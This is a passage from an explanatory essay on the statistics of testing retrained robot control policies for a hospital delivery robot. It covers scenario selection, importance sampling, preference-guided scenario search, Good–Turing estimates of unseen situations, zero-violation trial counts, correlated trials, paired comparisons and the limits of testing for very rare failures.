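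The scenarios should also vary in timing. Zhang and colleagues ran 8,000 pairs of trials on each of 14 policies. The two trials in a pair had identical actions up to a certain moment, then one continued undisturbed while the other had a sudden change, such as the target moving. The change lowered every policy's success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. They also tested three policies with a camera that moved mid-task and with one that was in the new position from the start. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded with either fixed view but failed when the camera moved from one to the other mid-task. A batch of scenarios that fixes everything before the robot moves can't reveal such failures, so the hospital should vary when the patient steps out as well as where.

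### How many factors does a fault need?

Whether testing all pairs of settings is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted these conditions for real faults. In 15 years of recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 reports gave enough detail to count them. Testing all pairs would have detected 97% of those flaws, missing only three, the most complex of which needed four conditions. Faults in early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server tended to need more conditions. One or two were enough to trigger over 70% of them, and none needed more than six.

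The figure for medical devices may overstate how well pairs work. Another 233 recall reports had too little detail for the conditions to be counted, and a failure that takes four or five coinciding conditions is probably harder to describe than one that takes a single wrong setting. Pairs also did worse in planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where they exposed over 80% of two classes of planning bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

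*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the maximum number of conditions that combine to cause a failure at four to six across six studies, one of which used deliberately planted faults. It calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Based on this research, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations of conditions, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

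The number of scenarios needed rises quickly with the number of factors combined. With $v$ levels per factor, covering all $t$-way combinations takes at least $v^t$ scenarios, and Kuhn and colleagues expect the practical number to be up to two or three times that. With three levels per factor, the minimum is 81 scenarios for four-way coverage and 729 for six-way coverage. The hospital has 400 scenarios with people in them, so it can probably achieve four-way coverage of a moderate list of factors, but not six-way.

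Kuhn and colleagues studied conventional programs and caution that the method may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events, as many of a robot's do. Tests can miss even a fault with a single trigger if they don't include the value that triggers it. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity, which was higher than Ariane 4's, caused a numerical conversion to fail. A test plan that used only Ariane 4 velocities would have missed this fault, however many combinations it covered.

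Studies of learned policies disagree about how changes interact. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation. For 16 of the pairs, success under both changes was within 6% of success under the more harmful change alone. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials per test on OpenVLA-OFT and found that combined changes reduced success more than independent effects would. Suppose one change leaves 80% of a policy's successes intact and another leaves 50%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 40%. Xie and colleagues' typical result corresponds to about 50%, and Fei and colleagues' to less than 40%.

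The two studies used different policies and tasks, and both measured task success rather than violations. Assuming that pairs are enough for a new policy would be unwise, because one of the studies suggests otherwise.

### Four ways to fill the batch

The supplier can ask nurses and safety engineers to list hazards, such as walking frames, wet floors and confused patients. Their lists can include dangers too rare to appear in any log. But these experts list situations that look dangerous to a person, and learned policies also fail in situations that don't. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared eight autopilots, four of them based on AI. All four AI autopilots had safety failures in cases that were not among the most critical, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the one or two types of scenario affected. Testing only the most critical cases would have missed these failures.

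Sampling scenarios from the robot's operating logs provides ordinary situations in realistic proportions, including routine ones that no expert would list. But it misses most rare events. A situation that occurs once in 5,000 encounters has only an 18% chance of appearing among 1,000 sampled at random. The logs also depend on how the current policy behaves. If that policy avoids the corridor by the canteen at lunchtime, the logs will contain few crowds, even though the retrained policy might drive through one.

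Combinatorial designs like the nine-scenario table cover combinations that experts didn't think of and logs don't contain. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), *ComOpT* found numerous failures in the Apollo driving system with this method. The method can't find failures that depend on a factor the testers didn't list, and *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) stresses that its value for learned systems depends on how testers model the inputs. The method also distorts frequencies, since a third of the scenarios in the table contain a child regardless of how common children are in the hospital's corridors.

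Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. If the robot narrowly avoids a patient, the next scenario might repeat the encounter in dimmer light or with the patient closer. This can expose a failure in far fewer trials than random sampling, but the search may keep generating scenarios similar to the first failure it finds. If it finds none, the policy may be good, or the search may have missed the scenarios in which the policy fails.

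A sensible batch could draw on all four, but the supplier should record where each scenario came from, because only random sampling with known probabilities supports an estimate of the violation rate. Suppose adaptive search finds 30 violations in 100 trials. That 30% depends as much on how well the search works as on how bad the policy is, so it can't be converted into a rate for the hospital. An expert's list has the same problem, because nobody knows how likely the expert was to think of a given scenario.

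### Oversampling dangerous scenarios

Random sampling doesn't have to follow the hospital's own frequencies. In importance sampling, the supplier deliberately draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in the hospital and $q(x)$ its probability in the supplier's sampling scheme, the estimated violation rate from $n$ trials is

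$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,V_i$$

where $V_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose sudden encounters, in which someone steps out just ahead of the robot, make up 2% of encounters at the hospital. The supplier draws 400 scenarios, each with a 50% chance of being sudden. A sudden encounter then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If the policy commits ten violations, all in sudden encounters, the raw rate is 10/400 = 2.5%, but the estimated rate for the hospital is 10 × 0.04/400 = 0.1%. If the supplier instead drew the 400 scenarios at the hospital's own frequencies, a policy with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 67% chance of committing no violations.

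The method gives large weights to violations in supposedly safe scenarios, so one additional violation in an ordinary encounter would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.59%. If learned policies fail in unremarkable situations, as the AI autopilots did, heavily oversampling dangerous ones can make the estimate less stable than plain sampling would.

The estimate also depends on $p(x)$, which usually comes from logs. If sudden encounters actually make up 4% of the total, the 0.1% estimate should have been 0.2%. If the scheme never draws some kind of scenario, $q(x)$ is zero there, and no weighting can make the estimate account for it. The number of trials needed for a useful bound is a separate calculation.

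### Searching for ethically difficult cases

The searches described so far need a clear measure of failure, such as the distance to a patient. Allocation problems often lack one. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adaptive search that learns what stakeholders care about while it chooses scenarios.

*SEED-SET* has two models, both Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a prediction for any untested input and a measure of its uncertainty. The objective model predicts a scenario's measurable outcomes, which for the hospital could be the delay on each ward and the robot's closest approach to a person. The subjective model uses those outcomes to predict a score for how much a stakeholder would prefer them. People find it hard to give such scores directly, so this model learns from comparisons in which the judge sees the outcomes of two scenarios and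 picks one.

Splitting the problem makes it easier to learn. In the largest test task, 40 numbers describe a scenario but only four describe its outcome, so the subjective model has to learn preferences over just four quantities.

The search chooses scenarios with a high value of

$$V(x) = I(g_x; y) + \mathbb{E}\left[I(h_y; z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[h_y\right]$$

Here $g$ is the objective model, $y$ the outcomes, $h$ the subjective model and $z$ the stakeholder's judgment. $I$ is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty given the data so far. $I(g_x; y)$ measures how much running the scenario should reduce the objective model's uncertainty, and $I(h_y; z)$ measures how much a judgment on its outcome should reduce the subjective model's. The last term, the predicted preference score, steers the search towards outcomes that the stakeholder will probably like. At each step,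 the search selects two scenarios, the simulator runs them, the judge compares the outcomes, and both models update.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o judged pairs of scenarios in place of human stakeholders. Its prompt described the task, listed the outcomes of both scenarios and stated a criterion, and the model answered "1" or "2".

Parashar and colleagues tried the method on three applications:

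- In power allocation, a scenario specified where to install local energy sources on a network, in versions with 5 and 30 connection points. The outcomes were fairness, cost, service to neglected areas and resilience. GPT-4o had to put neglected areas first and cost second.
- In fire rescue, a drone chose whether to spray buildings with retardant or keep exploring. The outcomes were chemical damage, fire damage and the risk of the fire spreading. Of the 30 numbers describing a scenario, only nine had any effect.
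- In route planning, a scenario was a starting point and a destination in a city, and the outcomes were the route's length and its exposure to pedestrians and schools.

Parashar and colleagues compared *SEED-SET* with random sampling and other search methods, including one that uses a single model to predict preferences directly from the scenario. The single-model method beat random sampling on the small power network but failed on the large one, while *SEED-SET* scored highest on both. *SEED-SET* also scored highest in fire rescue, where removing either the preference term or the two information terms made it perform worse. They report that it produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the other methods and 1.25 times the coverage. Coverage here means how widely the tested scenarios are spread out, not the share of combinations that appear.

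The team measured success with formulas written to match the prompts, such as service to neglected areas minus half the cost. A high score therefore shows that the search efficiently found what the prompt asked for, not that it found many ethical violations. The tests also differed somewhat from checking a retrained robot policy before adoption. In the power task, the scenario is itself the allocation, so the search looks for a good plan. In the fire rescue task, the drone flew the same recorded path every time.

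There is little evidence that GPT-4o can replace stakeholders. Changing the prompt, the model's randomness setting or the model itself made little difference, with average scores between 5.23 and 5.40. But most of these prompts specified which numbers to prefer, so the result shows that the model applies a stated rule consistently, not that it would agree with nurses about two wards competing for a pump. The one comparison with human data concerned people choosing how to travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The average waiting time was 87 in the scenarios that the model marked as likely air travel, compared with 47 among real air travellers. The team attributes this difference to its simulator.

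*SEED-SET* assumes that the policy stays fixed during testing and that the scenario space is known in advance. It also assumes that stakeholders answer truthfully, that their preferences don't change, and that the list of outcomes is complete. The policy does stay fixed within one month's test, because the supplier freezes the candidate. After retraining, the old trials describe a different policy, so the supplier would have to refit the objective model. The supplier could probably reuse the subjective model, because it links outcomes to judgments regardless of which policy produced them.

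Taken literally, the preference term steers the search towards scenarios that turn out well, but a supplier looking for violations needs the ones that turn out badly. Parashar and colleagues changed what "preferred" meant in two of their tasks to deal with this. In the fire-rescue prompt, they told GPT-4o to prefer more chemical damage and a higher risk of spread, and in the routing prompt they favoured long routes with high exposure. The hospital could replace the term with the predicted probability of a violation or, in corridors, with how far the robot's gap falls short of its stopping distance. The supplier could then add the failures it finds to the batch and run them on later candidates, although a policy can overfit to a batch that its developers know.

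### Estimating what nobody has listed

These methods can't find situations outside the scenario space unless the logs happen to contain them. ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that nobody has identified and that would lead to dangerous behaviour. The developers have to find as many of these as they can and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

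The Good–Turing rule estimates how often new types of encounter will turn up, even though nobody can list those types in advance. I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the probability that the next observation is of an unseen type as roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the hospital sorts 2,000 logged encounters into types, and 20 of the types appear exactly once. Then about 20/2,000 = 1% of future encounters will be of types that aren't in the log, or about one a day for a robot with 100 encounters a day.

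The rule makes sense if one imagines removing each encounter from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 1,999. It will be missing for exactly 20 of them, so 1% of the encounters were new relative to the rest. *Forking* (2026) gives the identity behind this. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$ and $N_1$ is the number of types seen once in $n$ independent observations, then

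$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the average probability of meeting a new type after $n-1$ observations, so for 2,000 observations the estimate is very slightly too high.

A single earlier sighting is hardly enough to build a good scenario, but the same rule can also estimate how often types seen only once will recur. The probability that the next encounter is of such a type is about twice the number of types seen twice, divided by the number of observations. With 15 types seen twice, this probability is 1.5%. Together with the 1% for types never seen, about 2.5% of future encounters would be of types that the hospital has seen at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for machine-learning systems, using a threshold for how many examples of a type count as enough.

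The 1% includes both harmless and dangerous types of encounter. An unseen type might be a visitor in fancy dress, whom the robot passes without trouble, or a patient lying on the floor. If every encounter of an unseen type led to a violation, these encounters would add 1 percentage point to the violation rate. This worst case is useful, but it is large compared with the rates that a gate is meant to detect.

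The estimate fails if the encounters are not independent draws from a stable distribution. If a school party meets the robot 12 times in one afternoon, a rare type of encounter that should have been counted once is counted 12 times. Fewer types then appear exactly once, so the estimate is too low. A new ward, a flu season or a retrained policy that takes different routes would change the distribution. *Forking* applied a pooled version of the estimate to text for language models and found that it closely tracked changes in novelty but underestimated its level.

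The estimate also depends on how finely the hospital defines its types. If "person in corridor" is a single type, almost no encounter is new, but if the type includes the person's exact position and clothing, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. The hospital should settle the definitions before counting, and use the same factors and levels as the batch so that an unseen type corresponds to a missing scenario.

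Finally, the log contains only what the robot could distinguish. If its laser scanner can't detect glass, the robot logs every encounter with a glass door as an empty corridor, and collecting more encounters won't show that the estimate is missing anything.

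## How many trials does the gate need?

A well-chosen batch can still be too small to reveal a fault. The simplest way to calculate the size needed assumes that the supplier draws scenarios at random from the population the hospital cares about, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. Both assumptions are somewhat wrong for the delivery robot, so the first numbers here are the best case.

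### The rule for a batch with no violations

If a policy's violation rate is $p$, a single trial is free of violations with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent trials are all free of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. The supplier wants this probability to be small for any policy that is too dangerous to adopt. If it tolerates at most a chance $\alpha$ of passing a policy whose rate is $p$, it needs $(1-p)^N \le \alpha$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

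$$N \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 5%, or 95% confidence, the rule gives these numbers:

| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 |

The number of trials needed is approximately three divided by the rate, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Each tenfold reduction in the rate therefore takes ten times as many trials. A rate of one in a million takes three million trials, and if each lasts one minute, a single simulator running at normal speed would need 5.7 years to complete them.

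The same rule gives an upper confidence bound for a batch of fixed size. After 1,000 trials without a violation, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/1000}$, or 0.30%.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the 0.30% bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). People often misread it as a 95% probability that this month's candidate is below the bound. That probability also depends on how good the supplier's candidates usually are. If every candidate had a failure rate of 0.4%, about one in 55 would pass, and every one that passed would be above the bound.

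### Separate bounds for people, allocation and rules

The 0.30% bound applies to the batch's own mixture of 40% human, 30% allocation and 30% regulatory scenarios. A policy with a rate of 0.6% in the human scenarios and zero in the others would average 0.24%, which is under the bound, and would pass the gate 9% of the time.

The hospital should therefore ask for a bound on each group. The bound is 0.75% for the 400 human scenarios and 0.99% for each group of 300. The bound for the human scenarios, in which the robot can injure someone, is two and a half times the overall bound.

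Each of these three statements has its own 5% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 14%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the supplier can allow each a third of the 5%, because the chance that at least one is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This widens the bounds to 1.02% for the human scenarios and 1.36% for the other two groups. Keeping the original bounds would take about 37% more trials.

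This correction is unnecessary for the adoption decision if the candidate has to pass in every group. A candidate with a human-scenario rate above 0.75% has at most a 5% chance of passing those 400 trials, and good results on painkillers can't improve that chance. The correction matters when the supplier claims to the hospital that all three bounds hold at once.

### Rejecting good candidates

A zero-violation gate also rejects policies that the hospital would want. A candidate with a true violation rate of 0.05%, one-sixth of the 0.30% bound, has a 39% chance of being rejected in a test of 1,000 trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, a candidate needs a true rate of about 0.005%, almost 60 times lower than the bound.

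Allowing one or two violations helps, provided that the supplier also runs more trials. If it simply relaxes the rule and keeps the 1,000 scenarios, the bound gets worse. With $k$ violations in $N$ trials, the exact upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = 0.05$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer violations. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.47% with one violation and 0.63% with two. The more familiar method, the measured rate plus or minus a margin, is useless here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no violations.

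The table shows how the number of trials has to grow if the limit stays at 0.30% and the chance of passing a candidate at that limit stays at 5%.

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance of rejecting a candidate with a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 | 39% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 19% |
| 2 | 2,097 | 9% |

The limit on the violation rate, the number of trials and the number of permitted violations must be chosen together. The hospital specifies the highest violation rate it can accept and the risk of a false adoption it will tolerate. The supplier specifies a rate it can achieve and how often it will tolerate the rejection of a candidate with that rate. The binomial formula then gives the smallest number of trials that satisfies both, along with the number of violations to permit. The closer the achievable rate is to the limit, the more trials are needed. A supplier that can manage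 only 0.15%, half the limit, needs about 8,500 trials with 17 violations allowed to keep its chance of rejection to 10%.

They have to settle all this before the test. Suppose the supplier plans 998 trials, sees one violation, and then extends the batch to 1,580 because one violation is acceptable at that size. A candidate whose true violation rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Anytime-valid tests allow a supplier to look at the results as they come in, but the supplier has to choose such a test at the start.

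### Severity should set the limit

Whether a violation rate of 0.30% is acceptable depends on how serious the violations are, which the formulas don't measure. At 100 encounters a day, a robot with that rate would commit about 110 violations a year, which might be tolerable if they were meals delivered to the wrong bay but not if they were collisions.

A limit per encounter follows from how often the hospital could live with an event, divided by the 36,500 encounters the robot has in a year. With some invented tolerances:

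| Violation | Tolerable frequency | Limit per encounter | Trials needed, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a person too closely | Once a week | 0.14% | 2,100 |
| Touches someone without injury | Once a month | 0.033% | 9,100 |
| Injures someone seriously | Once in 100 years | 0.000027% | 10.9 million |

The 400 human scenarios are too few even for the first row. If the supplier sold 100 robots and the tolerances applied to the whole fleet, every limit would be 100 times stricter.

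Aviation requirements come from the same kind of calculation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they add that a moderately dependable robot may already reduce the risk where it takes over work at which people often fail, such as some surgery. A hospital could find out how often its porters bump into patients before it decides how dependable the robot must be.

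Whether the people involved can avert the harm matters too, along with frequency and severity. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, calls this controllability and rates hazardous events by it as well as by severity and exposure. A visitor can sidestep a slow robot, but a patient on a walking frame probably can't, so the limit on close passes should be stricter near the patient.

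The supplier also has to record which kind of violation occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record a failure but not its type, such as whether a car's safety monitor missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They found that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

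### Why 1,000 scenarios may count as 149

A supplier that needs 1,000 scenarios will probably write 50 templates ("a patient steps out of a side room") and generate 20 variants of each by changing the lighting, the distances and the patient's clothes. A policy that handles one variant well will probably handle the others, so the twentieth trial of a template adds much less information than the first.

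The usual correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by a factor that depends on how alike the results are:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a template. $\rho$ is 0 if the variants behave independently and 1 if all 20 always give the same result. With $\rho$ = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 149 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.30% to about 2.0%. If $\rho$ were 1, the batch would be equivalent to 50 independent trials and the bound would be 5.8%.

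Adding more variants of each template hardly helps. With 20,000 variants per template, or a million trials, the effective number of trials would only rise from 149 to 167. The supplier has to write more templates instead. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) applies the same logic to robot hands that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. Its proposed protocol needs 93 different objects to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points.

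The 2.0% is approximate, because the correction comes from the variance of an average, whereas the gate depends on the chance of seeing no violations. Two policies with the same violation rate and correlation can have very different chances of passing. Suppose both have a rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.3. The first has a fault that affects about 6% of all the templates the supplier might have written, and it commits a violation in 31% of the variants of those templates. It passes a batch of 50 templates about 4% of the time, close to the 5% that the correction implies. The second commits a violation in every variant of 0.6% of templates and in 1.4% of trials everywhere else. It passes less than once in a million, because at least one of those scattered violations almost always appears in the batch.

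A batch without violations contains no information about $\rho$, so the supplier has to estimate it from earlier candidates that committed violations, or from something that varies in every trial, such as how much the robot's gap exceeded its stopping distance. The second option assumes that gaps and violations cluster in the same way, which may be false.

Templates are only one source of dependence. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, each simulated run contains a series of jobs, and each job starts from the state the previous one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the run as the unit of analysis or modelling the dependence, and warns that the standard corrections can be unreliable with few runs. If the hospital's supplier simulated whole shifts of 20 deliveries, a trolley knocked askew early in a shift could affect every later delivery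 in it. It would therefore be safer to count 1,000 deliveries as 50 trials, one per shift.

### Which population the bound describes

The 0.30% bound doesn't apply to the hospital's corridors if nurses and engineers picked the 1,000 scenarios by hand, because only random sampling links a batch's results to a wider population.

A hand-picked batch is still worth running, because a candidate that runs into the patient with the walking frame should fail however the scenario was chosen. The supplier could keep both a hand-picked set that every candidate has to complete and a random sample that supports the bound, but should apply the formulas only to the random sample.

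Even a random sample is representative only of the place it came from. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can fail far more often at one site than at another. A bound based on encounters from one hospital wouldn't apply to a second hospital with narrower corridors and twice as many visitors.

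Repeating trials can also make a test look larger than it is. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, a second run of the same scenario gives the same result, so running a batch of 1,000 scenarios three times produces 3,000 records but no more information than running it once. If the policy picks its actions partly at random, as the policies Peng and colleagues tested did, repeats show how often chance alone produces a violation in those scenarios, but they add no information about scenarios outside the batch.

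### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent

Suppose the candidate commits 20 violations in 1,000 scenarios and the incumbent commits 10 in the same scenarios. Both fail the hospital's rule, but the hospital is already running the incumbent and wants to know whether the candidate is really worse.

Most of the scenarios don't help to answer this, because the two policies get the same verdict in them. The informative ones are those where only one of the two commits a violation:

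| | Incumbent: violation | Incumbent: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: violation | 6 | 14 |
| Candidate: no violation | 4 | 976 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 scenarios in which the policies differ. If the policies were equally good, each of these scenarios would be as likely to count against one as the other, and the chance of a split of 14 to 4 or worse, in either direction, would be 3.1%. This is fairly good evidence that the candidate is worse. If the supplier forgot that both policies faced the same scenarios and compared 20 failures in 1,000 with 10 in 1,000, a standard test would give 6.6%. Pairing strengthens the evidence because it removes the six scenarios that both policies failed.

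The test's p-value can't fall below 5% unless the two policies' results differ in at least six scenarios, even if every difference counts against the candidate. A candidate that doubled the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would produce around two violations in 1,000 trials against the incumbent's one, too few for any test to distinguish the policies. A rule that adopts the candidate unless it is significantly worse would therefore let through nearly every small deterioration. The rule has to reject the candidate unless there is adequate evidence that it is not worse.

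One way to do this is to count only new violations, where the candidate fails and the incumbent doesn't. If there are none in 1,000 independent scenarios, the supplier can use the zero-violation rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the candidate's violation rate exceeds the incumbent's by no more than 0.30 percentage points. This guarantee is weak when the incumbent's rate is already low. If that rate is 0.05%, the candidate's could be as high as 0.35%, or seven times the incumbent's.

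### What robot studies actually do

Robotics researchers rarely run close to 1,000 trials. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 with experiments on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. Ten trials without a violation would give an upper bound of 26% on the violation rate.

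These papers mostly compare success rates, which is easier than bounding a rare violation, but they run too few trials even for that. Abuelsamen shows that with 20 trials per method, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 points are statistically indistinguishable. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) is the field's standard guide to careful evaluation. In its example, the evaluator didn't know which policy was running and matched each starting position to a stored image, but each policy got only 20 trials, two from each of ten starting positions. According to Abuelsamen, the apparently worse policy still had more than a one in ten chance of being better.

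Several recent works calculate what would be enough:

- *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ran ten episodes per task, which leaves a margin of about 30 points either way on a success rate near 50%. It recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task.
- According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and more if the trials are correlated.
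- *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, puts the cost of measuring one success rate to within five points at about 380 trials. Detecting a five-point difference between two policies with McNemar's test takes 600 to 1,500 pairs. Its own experiment had about 35 trials for each combination of policy and object, which is already two to three times the usual number.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two policies disagree, which nobody knows beforehand. Abuelsamen gives a figure of 57 pairs for a 20-point difference, assuming that the policies disagree in 30% of trials, and he says the literature doesn't report this rate.

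Researchers can run fewer trials if they grade each one instead of scoring it as a success or failure, because a grade captures how much better a robot did if it dropped the cup at the last moment than if it never moved. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with tests that can stop early, and Abuelsamen cites a comparison that took 80 trials with binary scores and 18 with graded ones. The hospital's supplier could compare how close the robot came to people in each scenario, and might then notice that a candidate has become less careful before it touches anyone. A graded score can't replace the bound on violations, because a policy may keep a generous distance on average and still run into one patient in 5,000.

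### Failures too rare to test for

Serious injury, the last row of the severity table, required 10.9 million trials. Engineers have argued since the early 1990s about whether testing can ever support such claims.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Engineers who ran one copy continuously would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. A reliable estimate requires more than one failure, so the real test would have to be longer.

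Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and each remaining one is rarer and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment, fitted the trend in its failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the required level. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take around 340,000 years.

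Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian argument, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Suppose an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and then watches a system run for $t_0$ hours without failure. The probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

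Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor has to observe a billion failure-free hours first. The same reasoning applies to trials. If the only evidence is 1,000 clean trials in a perfect simulator, the delivery robot has about an even chance of a violation in its next 1,000 encounters, which take ten days.

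An assessor who starts with a stronger belief in the system's reliability can claim more, but the claim then depends mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, and so essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-violation rule to show that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8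 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Other engineers have proposed several ways to reduce the number of trials. One is to count a more frequent event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Bishop (2016) suggested measuring crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year. The hospital could likewise count contacts instead of injuries. This works only if the share of contacts that cause injury stays the same, and retraining could change that share. A candidate that delivers 15% faster might touch people no more often but hit them harder.

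Another objection is that the fleet in the example is too small. In a mailing-list exchange about the study, the software engineer Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock asked whether a car is safe enough to release, whereas a fleet of that size exists only after the release. Airliners have an excellent safety record in hindsight, but the regulator has to decide whether to approve a new type before it has such a record.

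A third reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Zhao and colleagues combine test results with what an assessor can justify beforehand, for example by verifying a simple emergency-braking system that doesn't use machine learning. The assessor has to state only a partial belief, and the method then assumes the least favourable complete belief consistent with it. Suppose the hospital's engineers can justify 80% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.01%, and they want to claim that it is below 0.1%. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, 1,000 clean trials raise their confidence in the claim to at least 91%, and 1,731 raise it to at least 95%. The zero-violation rule requires 2,995 trials for 95% confidence, although that is a different kind of confidence. If the engineers can justify only 50% confidence beforehand, they need 3,270 trials, which is more than the zero-violation rule requires.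 Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify in practice.

Simulation changes the argument more than any of these. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but that engineers can test quickly. If one input arrives per month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their billion-to-one target takes only 16 days. They thought such systems were rare and that checking the answers would usually take longer than running the tests. A delivery robot fits the exception better than a flight computer because it meets about 100 people a day, while 1,000 simulators running in parallel could complete 10.9 million one-minute trials in under eight days.

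In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very large test campaigns feasible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, though others often attributed one to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts matter more, including whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

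In the hospital's full campaign of 10.9 million trials, a verdict program that wrongly flagged one clean trial in a million would flag about 11, so a perfect candidate would almost never pass. If the supplier generated all the trials from 50 templates, they would provide no more evidence than a few hundred independent trials. An error of one in 100,000 in how the simulator represents a patient's movements would exceed the rate the campaign was meant to measure.

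Retraining makes it harder to gather enough evidence from real use. One robot has about 3,000 encounters in a month. A fleet of 100 would have 300,000, enough to support an upper bound of about 0.001% on the violation rate if none led to a violation, but by then the supplier has replaced the policy.

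## What happens when the same batch is used for every retraining?

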